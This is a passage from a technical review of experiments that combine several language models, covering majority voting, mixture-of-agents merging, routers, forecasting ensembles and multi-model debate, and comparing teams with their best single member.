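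The relationship changed when Kim adjusted for each team's best and average member accuracy. Teams with higher strict diversity then gained somewhat more on MMLU-Pro. The pattern was similar but less certain on TruthfulQA and disappeared on MuSiQue. So variety seems to help a little among equally accurate teams. But once Kim knew the accuracy of all three members, none of the five scores improved predictions much about which teams would gain on new questions.

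*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing models for diversity alone can put weak ones on the team. The study compared eight ways of choosing teams from 23 models whose weights anyone can download. One method favored models whose wrong answers differed most, and its team of five included the three least accurate models in the pool. Another favored models that were right on different questions, and its first three choices were the most accurate model and two of those three weak ones.

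Descriptions of the models were also a poor guide to choosing a team. Marjanović and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had trained further on physics or chemistry. The ordinary Llama did better than both, even in physics and chemistry. Adding the specialists for their subject knowledge would have made the team weaker.

### Larger teams

Marjanović and colleagues also varied the size of the team, from 3 models to 20. They used three difficult science tests: Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level questions, and FrontierScience-Olympiad. Each model answered every question five times, so a team of ten cast 50 votes per question. They compared each team with a vote over five answers from its best member. Nearly all the teams did worse despite having many more votes, and larger teams usually lost by more. On Humanity's Last Exam, voting over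 five answers raised the best model's score from 29.4% to 32.2%.

The main exceptions were teams from a single model family, Gemma 4 or OLMo 3, which sometimes beat their best member. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that teams from one family work best. However, each of these teams had only two members, while most others had at least three. The two Gemma models are also similar in size, so that team may have done well because it was small and its members were about equally able, rather than because they share a family.

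Some losses may come from how the votes were counted. Many answers were free text, so a program had to decide which ones meant the same thing. A looser rule for grouping answers gave some teams a small gain on FrontierScience-Olympiad.

A builder can also enlarge a team by running the same model more times on each question. Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with 13 open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, using up to 30 runs per question. The table shows averages across the models.

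| Test | Accuracy of one run | At least one of 30 runs is right | Change in the vote's accuracy from 2 to 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 |

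Extra runs often produced a correct answer, but the vote seldom chose it, because a vote over many runs settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this explanation by estimating how often each model gives each answer and predicting the vote from those frequencies. The predictions were off by only about half a point on average. Making the word choice more random gave Qwen 2.5 7B a better chance of being right at least once, but the added variety was spread over wrong answers and the vote's accuracy stayed the same. Letting the runs read and revise one another's answers helped more on the mathematics tests, though that is a form of debate.

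The nearly flat results probably understate how much repeated sampling can help current leading models. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the answer first and the explanation afterwards. Two of their models reason before answering regardless of the prompt, and using 30 runs raised those models' scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points. The other models' scores changed by no more than a point. A mixed team of reasoning models therefore has to beat a stronger single-model team than most results in this table suggest.

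Mixed teams scored higher than their average member on these tests but lower than their best one. Fortuna and Bertalanič used half the questions to pick the best team of five from the eight strongest models, then tested it on the other half. The team scored 83.2%, compared with 61.0% for its average member. But one member, gpt-oss-20b, scored 86.8% alone and outscored the team in all ten random splits of the questions. A team of five smaller models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored 7.8 points above its average member and 2.5 below its best.

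The vote on Colombian law gives a similar result with much stronger models. The vote scored 84.3%, about ten points above the average of its 15 members, but four of them did better alone, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that greater reliability must come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus. That conclusion is too broad for an experiment that tested only an equal vote of all 15 models. Command R was right on only 57.7% of the questions, but its vote counted as much as Gemini's. A smaller team or a weighted vote might have done better.

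At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but some of that may be luck, because with 15 models choosing among four options, one model may pick the right answer without knowing the law. Chen gave models the same 79 questions from GPQA-Diamond with and without the answer options. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, every model failed on ten questions, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. A high oracle accuracy on a multiple-choice test may therefore considerably overstate what the models collectively know.

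### Estimates of quantities

Numerical estimates suit a mixed team better, because errors in opposite directions can offset each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate is ten times too high or too low. They capped errors at 3 so that a few wild guesses would not dominate the result.

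Averaging several runs of one model helped little. Across ten models, the average error fell from 1.84 with one run to 1.73 with five, a drop of about 6%, and to 1.71 with 30. A model tends to make the same mistake each time it answers a question. These repeated mistakes accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging any number of runs could remove at most the other 13%.

The team of five smaller models did much better. Its members were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Marin 8B.

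| Source of the estimates | Error with one estimate | Error with five | Error with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five-model team | 1.95 (average member) | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| OLMo 2 7B, the best member when run repeatedly | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.68 |
| Qwen3 14B, the best of the ten models | 1.59 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

Here a mixed team beats its best member, even when that member makes the same number of calls, and also beats Qwen3 14B, a model about twice the size of the team's members. The members' biases partly offset one another, since Mistral and Llama usually guessed too high and Marin more often guessed too low. The team's advantage is smaller when measured by the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference answer. The team's share was 38.4%, which is higher than any member's but about the same as Qwen3 14B's 38.6%.

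Some of the reference answers are doubtful. On 27% of the questions, the models' median estimate differed from the reference answer by a factor of more than 1,000. The correlation between two models' biases averaged 0.63 across all questions, but 0.41 when questions with doubtful answers were left out, so the models' real errors may offset one another better than the full results suggest.

### Forecasts of events

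Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. For yes-or-no questions, always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts per question among the available models. The best division spread them over a fine-tuned model, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and never gave all five to the strongest model. Every option used five forecasts, so the mixed team won with the same number of calls. *AIA Forecaster* reports that an average of ten forecasts beats one picked at random, but this is much weaker evidence, because the squared error of an average is never higher than the average squared error of its members.

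In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, asking whether two models could match or beat a third, stronger one without using its forecasts. The data came from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and covered 70 models in 16 overlapping groups. Within each group, they found the model with the best score and tried every pair of weaker ones, 1,121 pairs in all.

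| How the pair combined its forecasts | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Groups with at least one such pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6% | 8 of 16 |
| Weighted sum, with weights learned from other questions | 28% | 11 of 16 |

The weights clearly matter. They favor the better model, and because they don't have to add up to 1, they can also raise or lower all of a pair's forecasts together. If both models tend to give probabilities that are too high, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 would lower the combined forecast. A single model could benefit from the same correction, although a control experiment indicates that this can't explain most of the gains.

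A builder couldn't count on success in 11 groups, because each group had 70 pairs on average and Peng and colleagues used the test questions to identify the winners. But they also used those questions to choose the strongest single model, which made it harder to beat. Another concern is that the random split could put related parts of the same question in both the training and test halves. Adding members made little difference. At least one team of three succeeded in 12 groups, and at least one team of four or five succeeded in 11.

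The gains were larger for finance than for politics, but the best models were poor at finance. Their Brier scores there ranged from 0.210 to 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%. In politics, their scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.111, so weaker pairs had much less room to improve on them.

Averaging helps little when the models already agree. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast the results of 104 football matches. Their average forecast beat the typical model by only 0.0047 on the Brier score and did not differ significantly from any of the seven. With so few matches, the test could easily have missed a small real advantage.

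A study that favors a team of models may not compare the team with its best member. Peng and colleagues report that Schoenegger and colleagues found the median forecast of 12 models about as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters. That is useful for someone deciding whether to replace the crowd, but it doesn't show that the 12 models together forecast better than the best one alone.

### Choosing members that work well together

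Chen also tested teams of models of similar accuracy, drawn from six that ranged from 74% to 86.5%, and compared three answers from different models with three from the best model. The mixed teams did better in all 60 random splits of the data, by 1.0 to 5.0 points and by 2.7 on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for repeated runs of the best model. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more alike, the mixed teams led by 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

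This is probably the best evidence for mixed teams on questions with one right answer, since both sides made the same number of calls. It is consistent with Kim's low success rates, because most of Kim's teams were not made up of models of nearly equal ability.

A builder can also search directly for models that complement each other. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each possible team on practice questions, using its members' average accuracy, how rarely they fail on the same questions, and how differently they spread their confidence over the answer options. The last two measures have weights of only 0.13 and 0.05 relative to accuracy, so a weak model is unlikely to be chosen just for being different.

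The researchers chose teams of three from 11 open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the teams on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, using learned weights to combine the members' probabilities for each option.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best model, three runs with a majority vote | 71.9% |
| Three random models | 71.9% |
| Three models chosen for accuracy | 74.7% |
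| Three models chosen for accuracy and complementarity | 75.5% |

Most of the lead over the single model came from combining three accurate models. Choosing models for complementarity as well as accuracy added 0.8 points on average across the seven tests. This led to the same team as accuracy alone on four tests and raised the score by an average of 1.9 points on the other three. On six further benchmarks, it added 0.3 points.

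The comparison gives the teams somewhat of an advantage over the single model. The teams used each member's probabilities for all the options, while the single model's result came from a vote among three partly random answers. Such a vote can miss the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. A stricter test would use the single model's probabilities too.

Learned weights added only 0.1 points here over a plain average of the same kind of probabilities, which scored 75.4%. Such a small gain is unsurprising if the chosen models were similar in accuracy. Weights can correct more error when models differ in accuracy or all tend to forecast too high, as some of the forecasting pairs may have done.

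Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, choose a team's members by mutual information, which measures how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the correct one. Their method adds one model at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the uncertainty left by those already chosen. An accurate model that nearly always repeats another's answers adds little, so the method may choose a less accurate one instead. It outperformed the other methods they tested, given the same number of calls, on general knowledge, film reviews and MedMCQA, a set of medical questions.

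Teng and colleagues also included medical exam questions from MedQA. Their team scored 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for three runs of the best small model. Choosing models for accuracy alone produced the same team, so also considering complementarity made no difference. GPT-4o scored 84.7% on its own, so a builder with access to it would have gained far more by switching to it than by combining small models. In *From Small to Large*, a team of 12 stronger models voted on medical questions and scored just below its best member.

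Exam questions also leave out much of diagnosis. They supply the relevant facts and a short list of answers, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and which conditions to consider. Models could differ more at those steps, or they could all overlook the same condition, so the exam results are a weak guide to how a mixed team would diagnose patients.

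## Experiments in which one model merges the answers of others

An aggregator receives the members' reasoning as well as their answers. It could choose a correct answer that only one member gave, or combine good points from several answers, and so recover some of what voting loses.

### The original mixture-of-agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced the layered design that most later experiments copy. Their main version works in four steps:

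1. Six open-weight models, the proposers, each answer the user's request independently.
2. A program puts the six answers into a prompt with the original request. The prompt asks for one high-quality response and warns that some of the answers may be biased or wrong.
3. Each of the six models receives this prompt and writes a new answer.
4. One model, Qwen1.5-110B, receives the six new answers in the same way and writes the final response.

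This takes 13 calls. A two-layer version skips the third step and takes seven.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from an earlier GPT-4 model. The score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for length because such judges favor long responses. The team scored 65.1%. GPT-4o, the best single model of the time, scored 57.5%, and WizardLM, the team's best member, scored 51.3%. But without the length adjustment, WizardLM alone scored higher than the team, 62.3% to 59.8%.

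Wang and colleagues also tested whether the proposers need to be different models. The two-layer version scored 61.3% with six different proposers and 56.7% with six answers from a single proposer. They concluded that using a variety of models helps.

Another of their experiments undercuts that conclusion. They tried each of the six models as the proposer, with the same aggregator, and got 56.7% with Qwen1.5-110B and 63.8% with WizardLM. The diversity test also got 56.7% with its single proposer, which suggests that this proposer was Qwen1.5-110B. A team that drew all its proposals from WizardLM would have beaten the mixed team.

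### The 2025 reply

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared merging several answers from the best single model, a method called Self-MoA, with merging one answer from each of six models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Self-MoA scored 65.7% with six answers from WizardLM, and the mixed team scored 59.1%. Both methods used seven model calls and the same aggregator, so the 6.6-point difference comes from which models wrote the answers. The mixed team still beat a single WizardLM answer, which scored 53.1% in this study.

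The next experiment used three small models with different strengths: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder for programming and Qwen2-Math for mathematics. It tested 13 mixtures, each of six proposed answers, on MATH, CRUX (predicting what short programs do) and a corrected version of MMLU.

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, one answer | 60.9 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
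| Best model for each test, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 | 61.7 |
| Mixed team with the highest average | 65.8 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Self-MoA with the best model for each test | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 | 63.8 |

The paper's headline 3.8% average advantage is the gap between the last two rows. Achieving it requires knowing which model suits each test, because Self-MoA changes models between tests and the mixed team does not. A builder without that knowledge would naturally choose DeepSeek-Coder, which has the highest average of the three models. Merging six of its answers gave 59.7%, and two of the mixed teams beat that by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

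The top mixed team also scores 5.3 points higher than a single answer from DeepSeek-Coder, but 1.7 points lower than sending each test to the right specialist. The 0.35 figure favors mixing because it comes from the best of 13 mixtures.

A model that merges answers poorly can score lower than the model that wrote them. When Qwen2-7B merged six answers to each problem from the mathematics specialist, it scored 68.4% on MATH, while the specialist scored 69.6% with one answer.

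### Quality against diversity

To measure what makes a good set of proposals, Li and colleagues varied both the mixture of models and the randomness of their word choice, which gave about 70 sets for each test. They fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ,

where t is the merged answers' accuracy, q is the proposals' average accuracy and d is their diversity. The diversity measure, called the Vendi score, estimates how many of the six responses are effectively distinct. They rescaled q and d so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes α and β comparable.

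| Test | α (quality) | β (diversity) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

Both coefficients are positive on every test, so among equally accurate sets of proposals, the more varied ones led to better answers. But quality matters more than diversity. To offset a drop of one standard deviation in quality, diversity has to rise by about 3.2 standard deviations on CRUX and about 1.4 on MMLU. The coefficient β doesn't measure the value of adding different models, because part of the diversity came from making one model's answers more random.

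Mixing answers from two equally accurate models did not always beat using one of them alone. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each score about 66% on MMLU. Merging three answers from each gave 70.7% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for six Qwen answers and 71.3% for six Llama answers. In a longer procedure that had already merged 30 Qwen answers, adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding the weaker DeepSeek-Coder lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Someone using only Qwen would therefore gain from adding Llama, but might gain more by switching to it.

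The 2024 and 2025 papers contradict each other much less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues showed that a mixed team can beat six samples from a mediocre proposer. The WizardLM result in their paper already suggested what Li and colleagues later showed, that such a team can lose to six samples from the best proposer.

### A threshold for selection

*When Agents Disagree* proposes another explanation, that diversity pays only if the team can tell which answer is best. Let M be the average quality of the members' answers and O the quality a perfect selector would achieve. A selector of quality s achieves

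Q = s · O + (1 − s) · M,

so s is 0 for a random pick and 1 for a perfect one. If μ is the quality of the best single model, the mixed team overtakes it when s exceeds

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M).

In the chatbot example, M is 81, O is 96 and the best member scores 86, so the threshold for s is 5/15, or 0.33. The majority vote scored 85, which gives an s of 0.27, just below the threshold. The formula assumes that extra runs of the best model add nothing, much as Hong and Page's theorem does. If three runs of model A reach 88, as in the equal-compute comparison, the threshold rises to 0.47.

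The paper's experiment covered 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging to organ-allocation policy. Judges compared each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a score of 50% means no improvement. In the original scoring, the panel that picked a team's answer also graded it. The last column shows scores from two models that did not help pick the answers.

| Proposals from | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
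|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | panel picks one | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | panel picks one | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | members vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, three times | panel picks one | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet merges them | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The methods rank in mostly the same order when the judges change, though the advantage of picking shrinks by more than half for the team of three strong models. The success of the team with Haiku, a much weaker model, is interesting but came from an unplanned comparison.

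These results don't test the threshold itself. A pilot on eight tasks estimated s* at about 0.57, with a plausible range of 0.48 to 0.65, but the main experiment measured win rates, not selector quality (s), so a win rate of 81% doesn't mean that s was 0.81. The experiment also didn't establish that Opus was the best member. If the judges preferred Gemini's style, a panel that kept picking Gemini's answers would beat Opus without any benefit from teamwork.

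The choice of single proposer better explains why the two earlier papers disagree. Selection can't explain it, because both papers used Qwen1.5-110B with the same prompt to merge the proposals.

Other experiments contradict the paper's advice to select and never merge. When Wang and colleagues asked their aggregator model to pick an answer instead of writing one, it did clearly worse. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran one model eight times on long research tasks. With GLM-4.7-Flash, they compared keeping the run that reported the highest confidence with having the model write a new answer from all eight:

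- On BrowseComp, which asks for short facts that are hard to find online, merging won by 53.3% to 51.3%.
- On HealthBench-Hard, which grades long medical answers against a checklist, it won by 15.7 to 9.9. The score rose to 28.0 when the aggregator could also search the full record of each run.

A model's stated confidence is a weak basis for choosing among answers, so having a good judge choose instead might have narrowed these gaps. That would not help where the best answer combines parts of several.

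### What a checker changes

If a program can recognise every correct answer, as a proof checker can for formal proofs, s is 1 and the team's accuracy equals its oracle accuracy. The team can generate proofs until one passes, no matter how many members fail or how persuasive their failed proofs are.

An imperfect checker reduces this benefit. Suppose one of three answers is right, the checker always passes it, and the team picks at random among the answers that pass. If the checker rejects every wrong answer, the team is always right. If it passes each wrong answer 20% of the time, the team is right 81% of the time. If it passes each wrong answer 50% of the time, the team is right 58% of the time. A short set of software tests can be an imperfect checker, because a faulty program may pass all of them.

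*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a partial checker that works well. ARC puzzles show worked examples of one colored grid turning into another and ask for the rule. The system generates five candidates per puzzle and ranks them by how well they fit the examples. A random candidate was right 46.4% of the time, while two guesses chosen by rank solved 57.5% of the puzzles, about 95% of what a perfect selector could have solved. In most of the remaining failures, all five candidates were wrong, so more varied candidates could help more than better selection.

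Without a checker, the final choice usually misses more of the right answers that the agents find. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one of the agents in *PoTRE* (2026) found the right answer to 56.0% of the questions, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro the final choice among their answers was right on only 49.9%. That was still better than the best agent alone.

Free text is also harder to merge because an essay or policy analysis can be right in some places and wrong in others. The aggregator has to judge each claim, often with no more knowledge than the models that made it. A claim that appears in only one answer may be an insight the others missed, or it may be made up.

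A checker also helps repeated runs of one model, as in the earlier example of 100 programming problems.

### Tests with 2026 models

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, tested answer merging with models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions without web access. Grok 4.6 then organised their claims, agreements and conflicts into notes, and a separate call to Grok wrote the final answer from those notes. DeepSeek Flash graded every answer against a detailed rubric.

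| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Merged answer | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.6 |

The merged answer beat the average member by about five points but the best member by only 0.47 (95% interval −0.69 to 1.61), so five calls gave no clear improvement over one call to Opus 5. This is partly because the merged answer met only 51.1% of the rubric requirements that exactly one of the three models had met. Merging in a single call, without notes, kept 43.7% of them.

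The notes may not have caused the improvement. The method that used them scored 1.9 points higher than single-call merging across all 100 questions, but 1.7 points lower on the 68 questions where both methods are recorded as using the same model versions.

Merging answers can help even when they all come from the same model. In *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026), a mixture-of-agents built entirely from gpt-oss-120b averaged 77.7% over nine tests, compared with 76.3% for repeated sampling with a vote and 74.2% for one run. Merging raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 73.3% to 82.5% but lowered it on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, from 69.3% to 67.4%.

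Adding more layers doesn't reliably help. *ReM-MoA* (2026) reports that the standard design performs best with three layers and gets worse with more, at least when the aggregator is a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Mixing has a clearer advantage when the models do different jobs. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned well but often broke the rules for submitting a move, while GPT-4.1-mini followed those rules but played poorly. With the strong reasoners as proposers and GPT-4.1-mini as aggregator, every game finished normally, and the team won far more often than the reasoners did alone. Since GPT-4.1-mini improved reliability rather than chess skill, a better output format might have produced the same gain.

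### Sending each question to one model

Routing avoids merging, but the router has to choose a model before it sees any answers. According to *When is Routing Meaningful* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, July 2026), a Google DeepMind study, routing makes sense only if the models behave differently and the router sends rewordings of a question to the same model.

One measure of diversity represents each model by its scores on a set of questions, groups models with similar scores at every level of strictness, and adds up how evenly the models spread over the groups. By this measure, about nine of the 112 models in one collection supplied most of its diversity, and four of 11 did so in another. The measure shares a weakness with the diversity scores that Kim tested, because it counts a model that fails every question as maximally different from all the others.

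Huot and colleagues tested routers' stability by adding typos, synonyms, new sentence structures, full paraphrases and irrelevant padding to questions. Some routers look up similar past questions and pick the model that did best on them. When choosing among invented specialists, each perfect in its own field and useless elsewhere, these routers were accurate on the original questions but nearly random on the altered ones. A language model that read descriptions of the specialists was less accurate on the original questions but lost under five points on the altered ones. Real models overlap more than these specialists, so the drop would probably be smaller in practice. Stability alone doesn't make a router good, since a router that sends every question to the same model is perfectly stable.

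Routers can beat the best member by a small margin. Shihab and colleagues report results for 20 small models on LLMRouterBench, a collection by Li and colleagues (not the group behind Self-MoA). Choosing a model at random averages 48.8%, the best single model 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and a perfect router 91.6%. On the scale from *When Agents Disagree*, the best router has an s of 0.54, above the 0.45 needed to match the best single model. With larger models, the best router improved on GPT-5's average accuracy by about 4%, and routing could match GPT-5 at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers did worse than GPT-5 alone.

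Better router designs don't seem to close the remaining gap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods were within 0.22 points of one another on average, and even the best were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. The routers had mostly learned which models are good in general, so they failed on questions that only a few models answer correctly. Using ten times as much training data and larger, better-trained text encoders added only 1.24 points.

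Some of that gap may be luck, but how much depends on the models. When Lu and colleagues asked each of nine models the same questions ten times and counted a model as correct only if its majority answer was correct, 93% of the gap remained. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, studied five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used for training. Chance reproduced 0.096 of an apparent gap of 0.113. The versions included almost no real specialists, and neither routing nor voting detectably helped.

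Routers can gain mostly by matching models to types of task. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 current models 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi, ran each question twice, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right for $7.69 per run. A fixed table that assigned a model to each combination of task and language got 262 right for $3.33. Lee built and tested the table on the same questions, with only 14 per combination, so the accuracy gain would probably shrink on new ones. The best model missed 29 questions that another model got right, and choosing a model by task type alone could recover 21 of them.

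## Experiments with debate between models

In debate, unlike in merging and routing, each model sees the others' answers and can reconsider its own. In one problem from GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, one party venue charges a flat $200 plus $5 per guest for food, and another charges $25 per guest with food included. The task is to find the number of guests for which the two venues cost the same. If two models leave out the $5 food charge, divide 200 by 25 and answer 8, while a third gives the correct answer, 10, a vote before any debate returns 8.

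In the next round, each model receives the others' working. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) uses a typical prompt, which presents the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and requests an updated answer. The two mistaken models may switch to 10 because the third model's working includes the cost of food. The third model may also switch to 8 because the majority gave that answer.

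### What a debate can add

Debate could improve on the models' opening answers in three ways. One model might provide information that the others lack, or point out an error in their reasoning. The extra rounds might also help only because of the additional computation, which a single model could use on its own.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all members of a team receive the same prompt, their messages contain no information about the answer beyond what the prompt gave. An ideal reasoner would therefore learn nothing from them, but real models are far from ideal and can still benefit from seeing a worked solution. The proof also leaves out what models learned in training. One company's model may know a fact that another's doesn't, so a mixed team has a source of new information that copies of a single model lack.

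A team can correct its errors only if its members can tell a sound argument from a faulty one. To test whether they can, researchers have to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of voting on several answers.

### Debate against a vote on the same answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by also counting the votes before any model had read another's answer. Their teams were five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and they used seven tests. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results over all 14 combinations of model and test:

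| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 67.0% |
| Vote over five opening answers | 74.7% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 71.5% |

A vote on the debate's opening answers scored nearly 8 points higher than a single run, but the discussion that followed lowered the score by about 3 points, leaving a gain of 4.5. The vote also took less computation because it needed only those opening answers. Longer debates did worse. With Qwen, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

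The whole loss comes from the two mathematics tests, where the vote averaged 92.3% and the debate 81.5%. On the other five tests, both averaged about 67.5%. The worst case was simple arithmetic with Qwen, where the opening vote was right 99% of the time and the vote after two rounds of debate only 76%.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a mathematical model in which each member draws its answers from an urn of balls. Suppose a member's urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The member draws a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. After each round, it adds one matching ball for every answer it has read, including its own. If five members start with identical urns, they give three right answers and two wrong ones on average. Each urn then holds, on average, nine right balls and six wrong ones, which is still 60%. A member's accuracy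 is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate may drift toward or away from the right answer, but a member's expected accuracy never changes, so any improvement has to come from the vote.

The urn model also applies to a mixed team. Suppose one member is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, and each urn holds ten balls. On average, 2.1 of the three answers are right. After one round, the strong member's accuracy falls from 90% to 85.4% and the weak members' accuracy rises from 60% to 62.3%, while the team's average stays at 70%.

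The model counts every answer equally, regardless of how good the argument for it is. A member that recognised the better argument would give it more weight, which would raise that member's expected accuracy. The dispute over debate is therefore largely about how well models can judge one another's reasoning.

### An audit of nine studies

In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi published an audit of nine studies of multi-agent systems, including debates. In 318 cases, the studies' tables allowed the team to be compared with both a single pass and repeated sampling. The team beat the single pass in 123 of these cases, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the team was compared with repeated sampling. Only about 15 of the 53 had been large enough to distinguish from chance, so many of the wins over the single pass were already weak evidence.

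The audit also covers 474 comparisons with a baseline that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. The teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74% of cases. On average, they scored 5.1 points lower than repeated sampling and 1.2 points lower than single models with a matched budget, though the second figure comes from only two studies.

These averages don't show how often debate fails in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one paper supplied 180 of the 516 team configurations. Without that paper, the average deficit shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.9. The audit gives stronger evidence that comparing debate with a single pass can't establish a benefit from discussion.

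Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate between five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. After three rounds the team scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment makes it unlikely that debate is better by more than about 3.5 points.

In a control condition, the messages each member received from the others were about a different question. Debate with these irrelevant messages scored 55.0%, 1.7 points less than real debate. The members seem to have gained little from what the others wrote, though they may have gained from having a second and third attempt.

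The debate made the members agree. All five ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

### When another round lowers accuracy

A short calculation shows why a debate can help one team and harm another. Let p be the share of members that are right before a round. During the round, each wrong member has a probability u of being corrected, and each right member has a probability v of being misled. The share of right members afterwards is

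p + (1 − p) · u − p · v.

Accuracy falls if the last term is larger than the middle one, which happens when

p > u / (u + v).

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls this level the conformity threshold. If a round corrects 30% of the wrong members and misleads 10% of the right ones, the threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. A team whose members start at 60% accuracy improves, but one whose members start at 85% gets worse. Wrong members are three times as likely to change their minds as right ones, but the stronger team starts with so many more right answers that it loses more than it gains.

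| Members' average accuracy | Weaker team | Stronger team |
|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| After one round | 66.0% | 81.0% |
| After two rounds | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| After three rounds | 71.8% | 77.2% |

Both teams approach 75%, and each round closes 40% of the remaining gap. Software tests that reject harmful changes would reduce v and raise the threshold toward 100%. The formula assumes that u and v stay constant no matter how many members are right, but in a real debate a lone dissenter is probably more likely to change its answer than a member of a majority.

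The threshold applies to the average member's accuracy, and the team's majority vote can become less accurate even as that average rises. If five independent members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. If one round of debate raises each member's accuracy to 66% but makes them all give the same answer, the majority's accuracy drops to 66%.

### Does mixing models rescue debate?

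Most of these debates were between copies of one model. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argues that the remedy is to mix models. Its method, Heter-MAD, keeps the prompts and structure of an existing debate but picks a model at random from a pool each time a member writes, so one model may give a member's first answer and another may revise it. According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), earlier work supports mixing models more consistently than any other explanation for why debate helps.

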